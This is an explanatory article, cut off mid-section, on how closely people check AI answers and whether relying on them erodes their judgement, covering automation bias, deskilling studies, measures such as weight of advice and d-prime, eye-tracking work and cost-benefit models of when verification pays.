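# How closely people check AI answers, and whether relying on them weakens their own judgement

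## What relying on AI means, and when it becomes over-reliance

Relying on AI means acting on its output, such as sending a letter a chatbot drafted or moving on to the next X-ray because a program flagged nothing in this one. Psychologists were already studying the same behaviour in pilots in the 1990s. Now that people put all kinds of questions to large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent answers), the research also covers students, doctors, programmers and office staff. One concern is that people have limited time and attention, so they accept many answers without checking them, and some of those answers are wrong. The other is that people who leave enough of their thinking to a machine may get worse at thinking without it.

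### One question about a lease

Suppose a tenant wants to move out early and asks a chatbot whether her lease allows it. She pastes in clause 14, which lets her leave after six months with two months' notice, and the chatbot tells her she can leave in August. She doesn't paste in clause 31 because she doesn't know it matters. That clause removes the right to leave early from any tenant who has ever paid late, as she did in March.

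She makes four choices between the question and the letter to her landlord, and she probably notices only one or two of them. First, she chooses to consult the chatbot instead of reading the lease or ringing a friend. Second, she chooses how closely to read the answer. She might read all of it, including a caveat about other terms near the end, or only the first line. Third, she chooses whether to verify the answer, which means making any effort to test it, such as searching the lease for the word "notice" or calling an advice line. Finally, she adopts the answer, ignores it, or overrides it. Overriding means giving a different answer after seeing the chatbot's. Her letter doesn't show whether she spent an hour on the lease or ten seconds on the reply.

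*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 77 participants used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. Participants who let more of these errors into their final work tended to skip the task description, copy whole blocks of the chatbot's answers and keep returning to it. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. Asking the same chatbot again can feel like verification, but it may add no independent evidence. The study found an association between these habits and accepting errors, but it cannot establish that the habits were the cause.

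### Trust, reliance and the trouble with follow rates

Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can record. The two often don't match. The tenant may doubt the chatbot and still act on its answer because she cannot afford a lawyer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons for reliance that are unrelated to trust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of reliance.

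Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, especially when the person would have done better alone. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right and would have improved the person's answer. Appropriate reliance is telling right output from wrong, and accepting only what is right.

The words "would have done better alone" make some cases hard to classify. If the tenant had read the lease herself and overlooked clause 31, she would have sent the same mistaken letter, so it is debatable whether the chatbot did her any harm. Researchers have not settled whether such cases count as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten count every accepted error as over-reliance, while another ten look only at cases where either the person or the AI, but not both, was right to begin with. The remaining two sort cases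 by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The narrower count fits the idea better, but it requires knowing what the person would have answered unaided. Experimenters can find this out by asking for an answer before showing the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 did, but nobody records a first answer in ordinary use.

The simplest measure of reliance is the follow rate, the share of cases in which people adopt the AI's answer. A high follow rate alone doesn't show whether people rely on the AI too much. For example, suppose four tenants each have the same 100 questions about their leases. A chatbot answers 90 correctly. Each tenant alone would also answer 90 correctly, but would miss ten that the chatbot gets right. Each tenant would then agree with the chatbot on 80 questions and disagree on 20, and each of them would be right on ten of those 20.

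| What the tenant does | Final answers that match the chatbot's | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts every answer | 100 | 90 |
| Adopts the right answers, overrides the wrong ones | 90 | 100 |
| Gets every disagreement backwards | 90 | 80 |
| Never opens the chatbot | 80 | 90 |

The best and worst results in the table both have a follow rate of 90 per cent, and the tenant who never opened the chatbot matches it on 80 questions out of 100 without relying on it. This is why Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. The tenant with the worst result follows the chatbot on ten of 20 disagreements, as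 often as the tenant with the perfect score, but does so on the ten where the chatbot is wrong.

There is no agreed rate at which acceptance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests in use, which give different results on the invented numbers. Under the first, reliance is excessive when people accept answers more often than the system is right. The tenant who adopts everything therefore over-relies, accepting 100 answers when only 90 are right, while the tenant who gets everything backwards does not. Under the second, reliance is excessive when people accept wrong answers more often than right ones. This reverses the results, because the backwards tenant accepts all ten wrong answers but only 80 of the 90 right ones, while the tenant who adopts everything accepts both at the same rate. The third and strictest test compares wrong answers that replaced a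 correct judgement with right answers that would have corrected a mistaken one, and here it gives the same results as the second. A study that reports follow rates separately for right and wrong answers at least lets readers apply whichever test they prefer.

The tenant who adopts everything the AI tells her reaches the same result she would have reached alone, with far less work. Whether she is wrong to do so depends on how much effort checking would have taken and how much harm a mistake would do.

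All of this assumes that the question has a correct answer. If the tenant asks whether she *should* move out, no clause in her lease settles it, so nobody can show that she accepted a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that uncritical agreement is harder to detect in matters like life choices and ethical judgements, and may have greater consequences.

### Automation bias, cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender

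Three terms for leaning on machines turn up throughout the literature, sometimes as if they were synonyms.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, as airlines automated more of the monitoring that pilots had done themselves, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when a mostly reliable aid fails. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of looking for oneself. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, and half of the students had a monitoring aid. The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed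 an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Yet over all 100 events they did better than the others, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

Those students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains the bias mainly by attention and concludes that it affects experts as well as novices and that training cannot prevent it. Training can reduce part of it, though. In Skitka's second experiment, students who had learned about both kinds of error made fewer commission errors than students with ordinary instructions (2.59 of six against 3.84), but no fewer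 omissions. Much of the tenant's mistake was an omission. The chatbot's answer contained no warning about late rent, so she did not look for one.

Cognitive offloading is a broader term for handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a written list, and it is mostly harmless. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) gives the usual example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person keeps track of how the problem fits together. The tenant would be offloading if she had the chatbot find every clause that mentions notice or rent and then worked out for herself what the clauses mean together.

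If she had forwarded the AI's conclusion to her landlord with barely a glance, she would have adopted its answer with minimal scrutiny in place of her own reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish it from automation bias, which concerns particular errors, whereas surrender is a wider disposition to depend on AI and can still lead to a right answer. They also say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy available.

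Offloading and surrender are fairly easy to distinguish in theory but hard to distinguish in data. Shaw and Nave's experiments used a chatbot that was designed to be wrong sometimes, and treated it as a sign of surrender if people's accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. But someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it persuasive would show the same pattern. Telling the two apart requires evidence of how people reached their answers, such as what they opened and how long they spent on it.

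### Three claims about erosion

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish misjudging a single answer, the problem discussed so far, from overdependence, a pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning. They note that either can occur without the other. A tenant who asks a chatbot about every document she signs, and happens to get right answers every time, never over-relies in the sense above, but she may still be losing her ability to read a contract.

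People who worry about relying on AI tend to treat three claims as one: that people think less while they use it, that they do worse just after it is removed, and that they permanently lose an ability or a preference. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between effects *with* a technology, which occur during use, and effects *of* it, which remain in the person afterwards. The first claim is about effects with AI. The other two are about effects of AI, which appear within minutes in the second claim and over months or years in the third.

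To show that people think less while using AI, researchers have to measure effort during the task. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) took pupil and heart-rate measurements while students programmed, then tested what they retained 48 hours later. Many studies instead ask people how hard they thought, which measures their impression of their effort. Even a solid finding of reduced effort would be weak evidence of harm, because tools are meant to save effort. Peh and colleagues note that research on calculators through the 1980s found no harm to students' pencil-and-paper skills when ordinary teaching continued alongside, except in grade 4.

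To measure how using AI affects what people can do once it is gone, researchers need to test them without it and compare them with a randomly assigned group that never had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the second and better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, participants who had just lost access to an AI assistant solved 71 per cent of the test problems, against 77 per cent in the comparison group. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the session with the AI caused the drop, but it is weaker evidence that their skill declined. The assistant was removed without warning, the test followed at once, and participants could skip problems without penalty. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI performs,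 what remains?* that when AI is withdrawn immediately before a test, motivation or the sudden change of conditions may account for part of the result. An immediate test also cannot distinguish a lasting deficit from one that disappears by the next day.

Lasting loss of skill is by far the hardest to establish. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy, through disuse, of a skill the learner previously had. Showing this requires a measurement from before the AI was introduced, a long enough period of disuse, and a later test without AI, with the results compared to those of similar people who kept practising. Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot provide this evidence. Several have found that heavy AI users score lower on critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that such links do not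 establish that anyone's skill declined. People who dislike effortful thinking may simply use AI more.

Students may never have had the skill, which is a separate problem from losing it. Riva and colleagues use the word "never-skilling" for failing to acquire a competence during training. If a class writes better essays with a chatbot and then does no better than anyone else without it, the class has missed a chance to learn but hasn't lost a skill. The two problems need different remedies, since a person who has lost a skill through disuse can at least go back to practising it.

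The best-known evidence of actual deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time before their clinics adopted an AI aid and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This tests the claim more directly than any survey, because the doctors already had the skill and the comparison covers only unaided work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why the finding is still disputed. Only nineteen doctors took part, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. Few other studies attempt a comparison over so long a period, and most of the evidence that Riva and colleagues reviewed covers minutes to weeks.

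Claims about preferences and opinions need further evidence. Suppose the tenant was inclined to stay, talked it over with the chatbot, and now wants to leave. To show that the conversation had a lasting effect, a researcher would have to know what she wanted beforehand and ask her again weeks later, with no suggestion on the screen. The researcher would also have to compare her with tenants who never had the conversation, because people change their minds about flats anyway. Even a lasting change would not by itself be a loss, since she may have heard a good argument.

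## How attention and reliance are measured

In most experiments on reliance, participants answer each question alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. In the other common design, they answer once, with the AI available from the start.

Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice shows how each person responded to each piece of advice. If someone answers B, sees the AI recommend A and changes to A, the advice probably caused the change, although people sometimes change an answer just because they look at the question again. However, few people work out an answer before they ask a chatbot. Participants must think about the question first, which also gives them an answer to defend, so the design cannot show how often they would otherwise have skipped the thinking.

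Asking people once is closer to ordinary use, but someone who gives the same answer as the AI may have adopted it or may have known it already. Researchers can partly solve this by having a randomly chosen group answer without the AI. The difference between the groups gives the average effect of having the AI, but doesn't show which people the AI misled or on which questions. Only four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design, and some of those also asked people twice.

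### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, the AI suggests 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her estimate and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it.

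The weight-of-advice formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI suggests 42 and a person moves from 40 to 46 after a second look at the question, the weight is 3, which isn't a useful measure of how much she relied on the advice. The weight also doesn't show whether the change made the estimate more accurate. If the true figure is 45, someone who follows advice from 40 to 55 starts five points away and ends ten points away.

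In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured these weights in a forecasting game. As part of a university course, 69 participants played city managers who had to make predictions, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. The researchers gave them advice that was fixed in advance but labelled as coming from the organisation's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers calculated the weights in two ways.

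| Label on the advice | One weight fitted to all rounds (95% interval) | Average of participants' own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The company's AI ranks first by one calculation and last by the other. The fitted weight counts each round in proportion to the square of the distance between the advice and the first estimate. If a participant moves 2 points towards advice that is 10 points away in one round, and 70 points towards advice that is 100 points away in another, her weights are 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.45. The fitted weight is about 0.70, because the second round counts a hundred times as much. The higher fitted weights therefore suggest that people moved a larger share of the distance when the advice was far from their own estimate.

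Neither column shows which label people rely on most, because the intervals are wide and overlap heavily. Every participant also saw the labels in the same order and on different tasks, so a difference could come from the tasks. The study does support the conclusion that people used the advice substantially while keeping a good part of their own estimate. When both AIs gave advice at once, people's first estimate had a weight of 0.35, compared with 0.37 for the company's AI and 0.28 for the personal one.

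An average can also combine people who usually look at the advice with people who rarely do. In two rounds of the game, participants had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's advice, and they obtained it 51 per cent of the time. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it, about 34 of the 69 participants would have done so in exactly one of the two rounds. Only 12 did, while 28 never obtained it and 29 did so both times. The game also recorded failed attempts. With ten-character codes and an eight-second limit, participants tried 58 times and succeeded 27 times, so counting only successes would have meant mistaking 31 failed attempts for a lack of interest.

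### Counting good and bad changes of mind

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can ask each question before and after showing people the AI's answer, then count helpful changes separately from harmful ones. Suppose a woman initially disagrees with an AI on 60 yes-or-no questions. On 40 of them she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer on 30. Her relative AI reliance is the share of these wrong answers she corrects, 30 of 40, or 0.75. On the other 20 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 8. Her relative self-reliance is the share of these right answers she keeps, 8 of 20, or 0.4. Raees and Papangelis trace both measures to a 2023 paper by Max Schemmer and colleagues.

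A study needs both numbers because someone who adopts every AI answer scores 1 on relative AI reliance but 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse. The woman in the example got 38 of the 60 questions right, two fewer than if she had adopted every AI answer.

Studies can report very different figures for the same behaviour depending on the denominator they use, so anyone comparing two studies has to check it first. The woman gave up 12 right answers for wrong ones. Dividing by the 20 questions on which the AI was wrong gives an over-reliance rate of 60 per cent. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance divides by all 60 disagreements instead, which gives 20 per cent.

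Both shares leave out questions that the person and the AI each got wrong. One example is the tenant who would have overlooked clause 31 by herself. The chatbot's answer may have made her surer of her mistake and less likely to ring an advice line, but neither share would reflect that.

### Telling right advice from wrong

People can catch many of an AI's errors because they recognise them, or because they override a great deal of everything. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") separates the two. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research in the 1950s. Applied to advice, it treats a wrong answer from the AI as the signal and an override as a detection:

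d′ = z(share of wrong advice overridden) − z(share of right advice overridden)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person overrides right and wrong advice equally often and so cannot tell them apart. The criterion c is −½ times the sum of the same two z values. It is positive when the person is reluctant to override advice and negative when they are ready to do so.

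The table compares the woman from the last example with two other invented people who face the same 60 disagreements.

| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | d′ | c | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman above | 8 of 20 | 10 of 40 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 38 of 60 |
| A warier person | 14 of 20 | 22 of 40 | 0.40 | −0.33 | 32 of 60 |
| A more discerning person | 16 of 20 | 4 of 40 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 52 of 60 |

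The warier person catches nearly twice as many errors as the woman, but is no better at telling bad advice from good and rejects so much good advice that their final score is lower. A warning that the AI makes mistakes could likewise cut over-reliance sharply just by making people warier, and it would look like a success in a study that reported only the errors caught.

Calculating d′ requires many questions per person. If someone never overrides anything, both z values are infinite, so researchers have to adjust the shares first. The standard version also assumes that people's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong advice, which may not be true. A high d′ doesn't prove that someone checked the answers, since a person who knows the subject can spot a wrong answer without checking it.

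### Time, gaze and clicks

To see whether people check AI answers, researchers have to observe them while they work. The simplest measure is the time people spend on an answer, but it is easy to misread because someone who accepts an answer in three seconds may be careless or may know the subject well. Comparing the times for right and wrong answers helps to distinguish these cases. A knowledgeable person should accept right answers quickly but stop at wrong ones, whereas a careless person will accept both at about the same speed.

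Eye tracking measures how long people look at each part of a screen. A camera follows the eyes, and software records fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Researchers draw boxes around parts of the screen and add up the fixation time in each. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (2025) defines attention to a box as the fixation time inside it divided by total fixation time. If someone's fixations on a page total 40 seconds, and 6 of those are on the sources, the sources get 0.15 of the attention. The pattern of movement also matters for verification, because a person comparing a claim with its source has to look at both. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* singles out time on the sources, returns to them, and movements between regions of the screen.

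Cho and Lim (2026), in *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, tracked the eye movements of 23 university students reading chatbot answers on simulated screens. Each student saw four ways of showing sources: small labels at the ends of sentences, a row of cards above the answer, a panel beside it, and bare web addresses beneath each part of it. The students noticed the cards almost at once and the bare addresses last. More students preferred the labels than any other format, but students spent only about half as long looking at the labels as at the stand-alone formats.

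Cards and panels may not make people check more. Cho and Lim, who also interviewed the students, suggest that the long looks came from students working out which source belonged to which sentence. A long look can mean careful reading, confusion or a failed search, and researchers can't tell which from gaze alone. The students also weren't shown any deliberately misleading sources, so the experiment couldn't test whether looking at a source helped anyone catch an error.

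Questionnaire answers in the same study showed no detectable difference between the four layouts, though with 23 participants, small differences in how the layouts felt could have gone undetected. The result shows that people's answers about an interface can fail to reflect large differences in how they look at it.

The size and number of the boxes can distort the results. Large boxes collect more gaze than small ones, and a layout with ten source labels has ten boxes, while another has one. Treating every box as a separate observation would make the sample of 23 students seem much larger than it is. Cho and Lim avoided this by calculating one set of figures for each student and layout.

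Laboratory equipment also limits what researchers can study. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 36 people as they used imitation Google pages with an AI summary above the ordinary results. Participants engaged more with the summary than with the results below it. But the researchers had removed the source links from the summaries because of difficulties with the eye tracker, so the recordings cannot show whether anyone would have looked at the sources. In pilot sessions, people took longer when the researcher stayed in the room, so the researcher left. People who know that a camera is following their eyes may likewise take more care than they would at home.

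Researchers still mostly assume that where people look is linked to how well they judge. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of the field, found that many papers report gaze and performance side by side without testing whether one predicts the other. Software can also misinterpret gaze. In *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), people tried an AI assistant that used their eye movements to infer where they needed help with a text. They found its help better targeted than a text-only version's, but pointed out cases where it had misread their gaze.

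Search engines and chatbots can record clicks on sources during ordinary use, without a camera. A click shows that someone opened a source, but not that they read it. A missing click is harder to interpret, because people can decide that a source looks reliable from its name or preview without opening it. Hovering the pointer over a source is weaker evidence of checking than a click, but stronger than doing neither. Cho and Lim cite an earlier study of AI search tools in which participants hovered over an average of two sources per session, and one participant reported checking only that sources existed.

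### What people take in when they write with AI

Researchers can also measure people's attention by asking them what their finished text contains. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 62 people write an announcement or an advertisement with a chatbot's help. Software then split each person's final draft into single facts, such as the time a coach leaves, and the person answered multiple-choice questions about up to 20 of them. Participants answered 74 per cent of 1,187 questions correctly.

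Each question had four options, so guessing every answer would have given an average score of 25 per cent. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew only about two thirds of the facts in texts they had submitted minutes earlier. It is unclear how much the AI contributed to this, because no comparison group wrote without it, and people also forget details of what they write themselves.

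The researchers then tried to predict the answers from mouse and keyboard records. Their model tracked each fact from the chat into the draft and recorded when the person pointed at it, copied it or edited the words around it. It reached a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates on the facts people recognised and the facts they missed. Single actions were of little use for prediction, while returning to a fact, revising it, and comparing the chat with the draft were more useful. However, a person can recognise a fact, such as that the coach leaves at eight, without ever having checked it.

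### A log study with planted errors

Liu and colleagues linked such records to the errors people let through. For a quiz, their 77 participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with a chatbot and once without. They also summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each attempt at a task. The researchers gave the chatbot a wrong ranking for the quiz, 11 errors for the summary and 20 for the trip, and instructed it to defend them if anyone objected.

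For the summary and trip tasks, over-reliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. For the quiz, it was the difference between a participant's scores with and without the chatbot, rescaled against the rest of the group.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 held up on data the researchers had set aside. Over-reliance was markedly high or low in 18 of those 54. The researchers then read typical examples and described five patterns.

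| Behaviour | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result |
| Starting the task (summary and trip) | Did not show this early reading pattern | Read through the task page before doing anything else |
| Consulting the chatbot (quiz) | Went back to its answer for each item they ranked | Read its answer, then ranked a series of items on their own |
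| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted a long passage | Placed the cursor precisely and changed particular words |
| Hesitating (quiz) | Paused, asked a follow-up question, then accepted the answer | Did not show this pattern |

Part of the link between copying and over-reliance comes from the scoring. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes every error in it, while someone who writes a short trip plan has less room for errors and can score well without checking anything. Each stretch of behaviour is also labelled with the participant's score for the entire task, so the records don't show whether the participant accepted an error during that stretch.

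The researchers instructed the chatbot not to back down, and the hesitation pattern, which covered nine participants, depends on that instruction. One participant pointed out in a follow-up question that there is no air on the moon, which was a good reason to doubt the chatbot's high ranking for matches. Another argued with the chatbot over its ranking and reported that "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues reply that real models often stick to their mistakes too, but follow-up questions would have been more useful with a model that sometimes admitted its errors.

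Planted errors are useful because researchers know where they are, but planting many of them can change how participants behave. Few people would keep using a travel guide with 20 false statements about one city, and participants who notice the first few errors may start to look for more. When errors are rare, people have less reason to look and may miss a larger share of them, even though the total harm is smaller. Someone who misses 60 per cent of errors will accept 12 if 20 answers in 100 are wrong. If only one in 100 is wrong, someone who misses every error will accept only one. The number of errors participants accept in a laboratory therefore does not reliably show how many people accept in daily life, and the share they accept may differ too.

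Liu and colleagues also asked participants afterwards how they had worked. The replies were often vague, and some put the participant in a good light. One participant who over-relied heavily on the chatbot said they had given it the article and, after a rough review, found its summary "basically consistent with the article". Having people think aloud while they work might give better evidence, but in pilot tests it either interfered with the task or gradually stopped when nobody was supervising.

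The researchers point out that participants may have accepted answers quickly to manage the 15-minute limit. They had also told participants to use the chatbot, and chosen tasks that would be hard to finish in time without it. Ranking matches too highly in the imagined moon scenario had no real consequences, so a participant may have had little reason to spend her remaining minutes checking.

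## When checking an answer is worth the effort

Checking takes time, so it makes sense only when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

check if: chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a man asks a chatbot when a shop closes. If the answer is wrong, he wastes a trip, a loss he values at $20. Checking the shop's website takes $1.50 worth of his time and catches only 80 per cent of the chatbot's errors, because the website is sometimes out of date too. If the chatbot is wrong a share p of the time, checking saves him an average of p × 0.8 × $20, or $16p. Checking is therefore worth the effort only when p is above about 9.4 per cent.

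| Chatbot's error rate | Average cost if he checks | Average cost if he doesn't | Errors that get past him if he chooses sensibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.50 + $0.80 = $2.30 | $4.00 | 4 per 100 answers |
| 5% | $1.50 + $0.20 = $1.70 | $1.00 | 5 per 100 answers |

When the chatbot's error rate falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the user stops checking its answers. He used to accept a fifth of the wrong answers and now accepts all of them, so a study of over-reliance would record a sharp decline in his judgement. Errors now get past him in 5 of every 100 answers, up from 4. He is still better off, because the extra errors cost him an average of 20 cents per answer and he no longer spends $1.50 on each check.

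### How long to keep looking

People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who reads an AI's draft looking for an error. If there is one, it takes five minutes to find on average, and each further minute of checking is less likely to find it than the one before. An error takes up ten minutes if the worker finds and fixes it and 600 if the worker misses it, so finding one saves 590 minutes.

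At the start, a minute of looking has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there. It therefore saves about 590/5, or 118, minutes times the error rate, and is worth spending only if the error rate is above 5/590, or 0.85 per cent. Above that threshold, the best checking time is

minutes of checking = 5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%)

This comes to about 12 minutes when one draft in ten contains an error and about four minutes when one in 50 does. In both cases the worker stops checking when 0.85 per cent of drafts still go out with an error. A more accurate AI therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that slip through, until it is so accurate that the worker stops checking altogether. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that slip through. If the AI linked each claim to the exact passage supporting it, and the average search took two minutes instead of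 five, the share of faulty drafts going out would fall to 0.34 per cent.

Tasks with several steps call for more checking, because errors compound. An AI agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 60 per cent of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates the best points for a person to confirm an agent's work. In its image-editing task, the best choice is to confirm nearly every step once accuracy per step is 70 per cent or lower.

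### Rare errors and other people's losses

If a mistake would cost $50,000, the same $1.50 check is worth making even when the AI is wrong only once in 1,000 answers. It saves $40 on average, although almost every check finds no mistake.

That calculation assumes that the check still finds 80 per cent of errors, but people tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that very accurate output can therefore become more expensive to verify. If boredom reduced the detection rate to 2 per cent, the check would save only $1 and would no longer be worth its cost. The danger would be as great as before, so it would make sense to find a better check, such as a program that compares every figure with a reference table.

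Rare errors are also hard to learn about from experience. Someone who has carefully checked 100 answers and found them all correct can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. To have the same confidence that the rate is below some other threshold, they would need to check about 3 divided by that threshold answers and find no errors. For Lijo's worker this means 352 drafts, and for an error rate of one in 1,000 about 3,000.

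The rule also gives a different result when the person checking doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose the $20 error costs an employee only $5 and her employer bears the rest. Checking is in her own interest only if the AI is wrong more than 37.5 per cent of the time, but her employer would want her to check whenever the error rate is above 9.4 per cent. At an error rate of 20 per cent, she skips the check without making any mistake in reasoning.

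Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict for workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In their model, a better AI can make the employer worse off. In their main example, workers succeed at the task 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. One worker is poor at spotting AI errors, and doing the task takes him 1 point of effort. Handing it over would save that effort but lose him 10 per cent of 14 points, or 1.4, so he does it himself. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 per cent, he would lose only 0.7 points, so he hands it over. The employer then loses 5 per cent of 26 points, or 1.3, and gains only 0.3 from the saved effort.

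In the same model, more workers check what they hand over if the employer can observe checking and pays for it. But paying for visible checking could also encourage workers to open the source and only pretend to check it, especially if the employer can't easily tell the difference.

Many people may also rely on the same answer. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can ignore, trust or verify an AI summary of scientific papers, and notes that everyone who trusts the summary shares any error in it. Trusting it may be sensible for each reader, but if nobody verifies it, nobody can warn the others of a mistake.

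### Rational inattention

Under the simple rule, people either check an answer or don't. The economist Christopher Sims developed a more general theory, rational inattention, in the early 2000s. It assumes that people cannot take in all the information available to them, but can choose what to attend to and how closely, weighing the value of knowing more against the effort.

Models of this kind usually measure effort by the expected fall in entropy. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that equals zero when someone is sure and is highest when every possibility seems equally likely:

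entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all the possibilities)

Someone who thinks two outcomes are equally likely has an entropy of 0.69. If she investigates until she is 90 per cent sure of one, it falls to 0.33. The effort this takes is proportional to the reduction in entropy, and she chooses the investigation with the highest expected payoff after subtracting that effort.

*Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), reports that under these assumptions, people's choices respond more closely to the facts when the stakes rise or information takes less effort to acquire. If information takes enough effort, or people are confident enough to begin with, they may consider only one option. By the same reasoning, a user who grows more confident in a chatbot may check its answers a little less for a while and then stop checking completely.

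*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies the theory to a person who gets help from a machine. The machine provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information that takes no effort to absorb, and the person decides how much more to find out. According to the paper, this input always improves the person's overall accuracy, but it can make some errors more common.

In an invented example, an inspector has 1,000 parts, of which 100 are faulty, and a correct verdict is worth twice the price of a unit of information. At that price, a part is worth examining only if its chance of being faulty is above about 12 per cent. For these parts the chance is 10 per cent, so she passes them all unseen and misses all 100 faults. Now a machine identifies 667 parts as certainly sound. The chance of a fault among the other 333 is 30 per cent, so she starts examining them. The theory's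 equations predict that she will miss about 30 faults and reject about nine sound parts, where before she rejected none. Her accuracy rises from 90 to 96 per cent, but the machine has also led her to work harder.

### Advice first, investigation second

Boyacı and colleagues' guarantee covers problems with two possible states of the world, such as faulty or sound, and two possible actions. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, asked how far it extends. Their model has four steps:

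1. A person starts with a probability for each possible state.
2. She receives the AI's advice, which costs nothing to read, and updates those probabilities correctly.
3. She decides how much more to find out, and pays for it in effort.
4. She acts on what she then believes.

They compare two measures, each with and without the advice. Decision quality is the average payoff of the final action. Net value is decision quality minus the effort of investigating. An employer or a patient cares mostly about decision quality, while the person doing the work also cares about effort.

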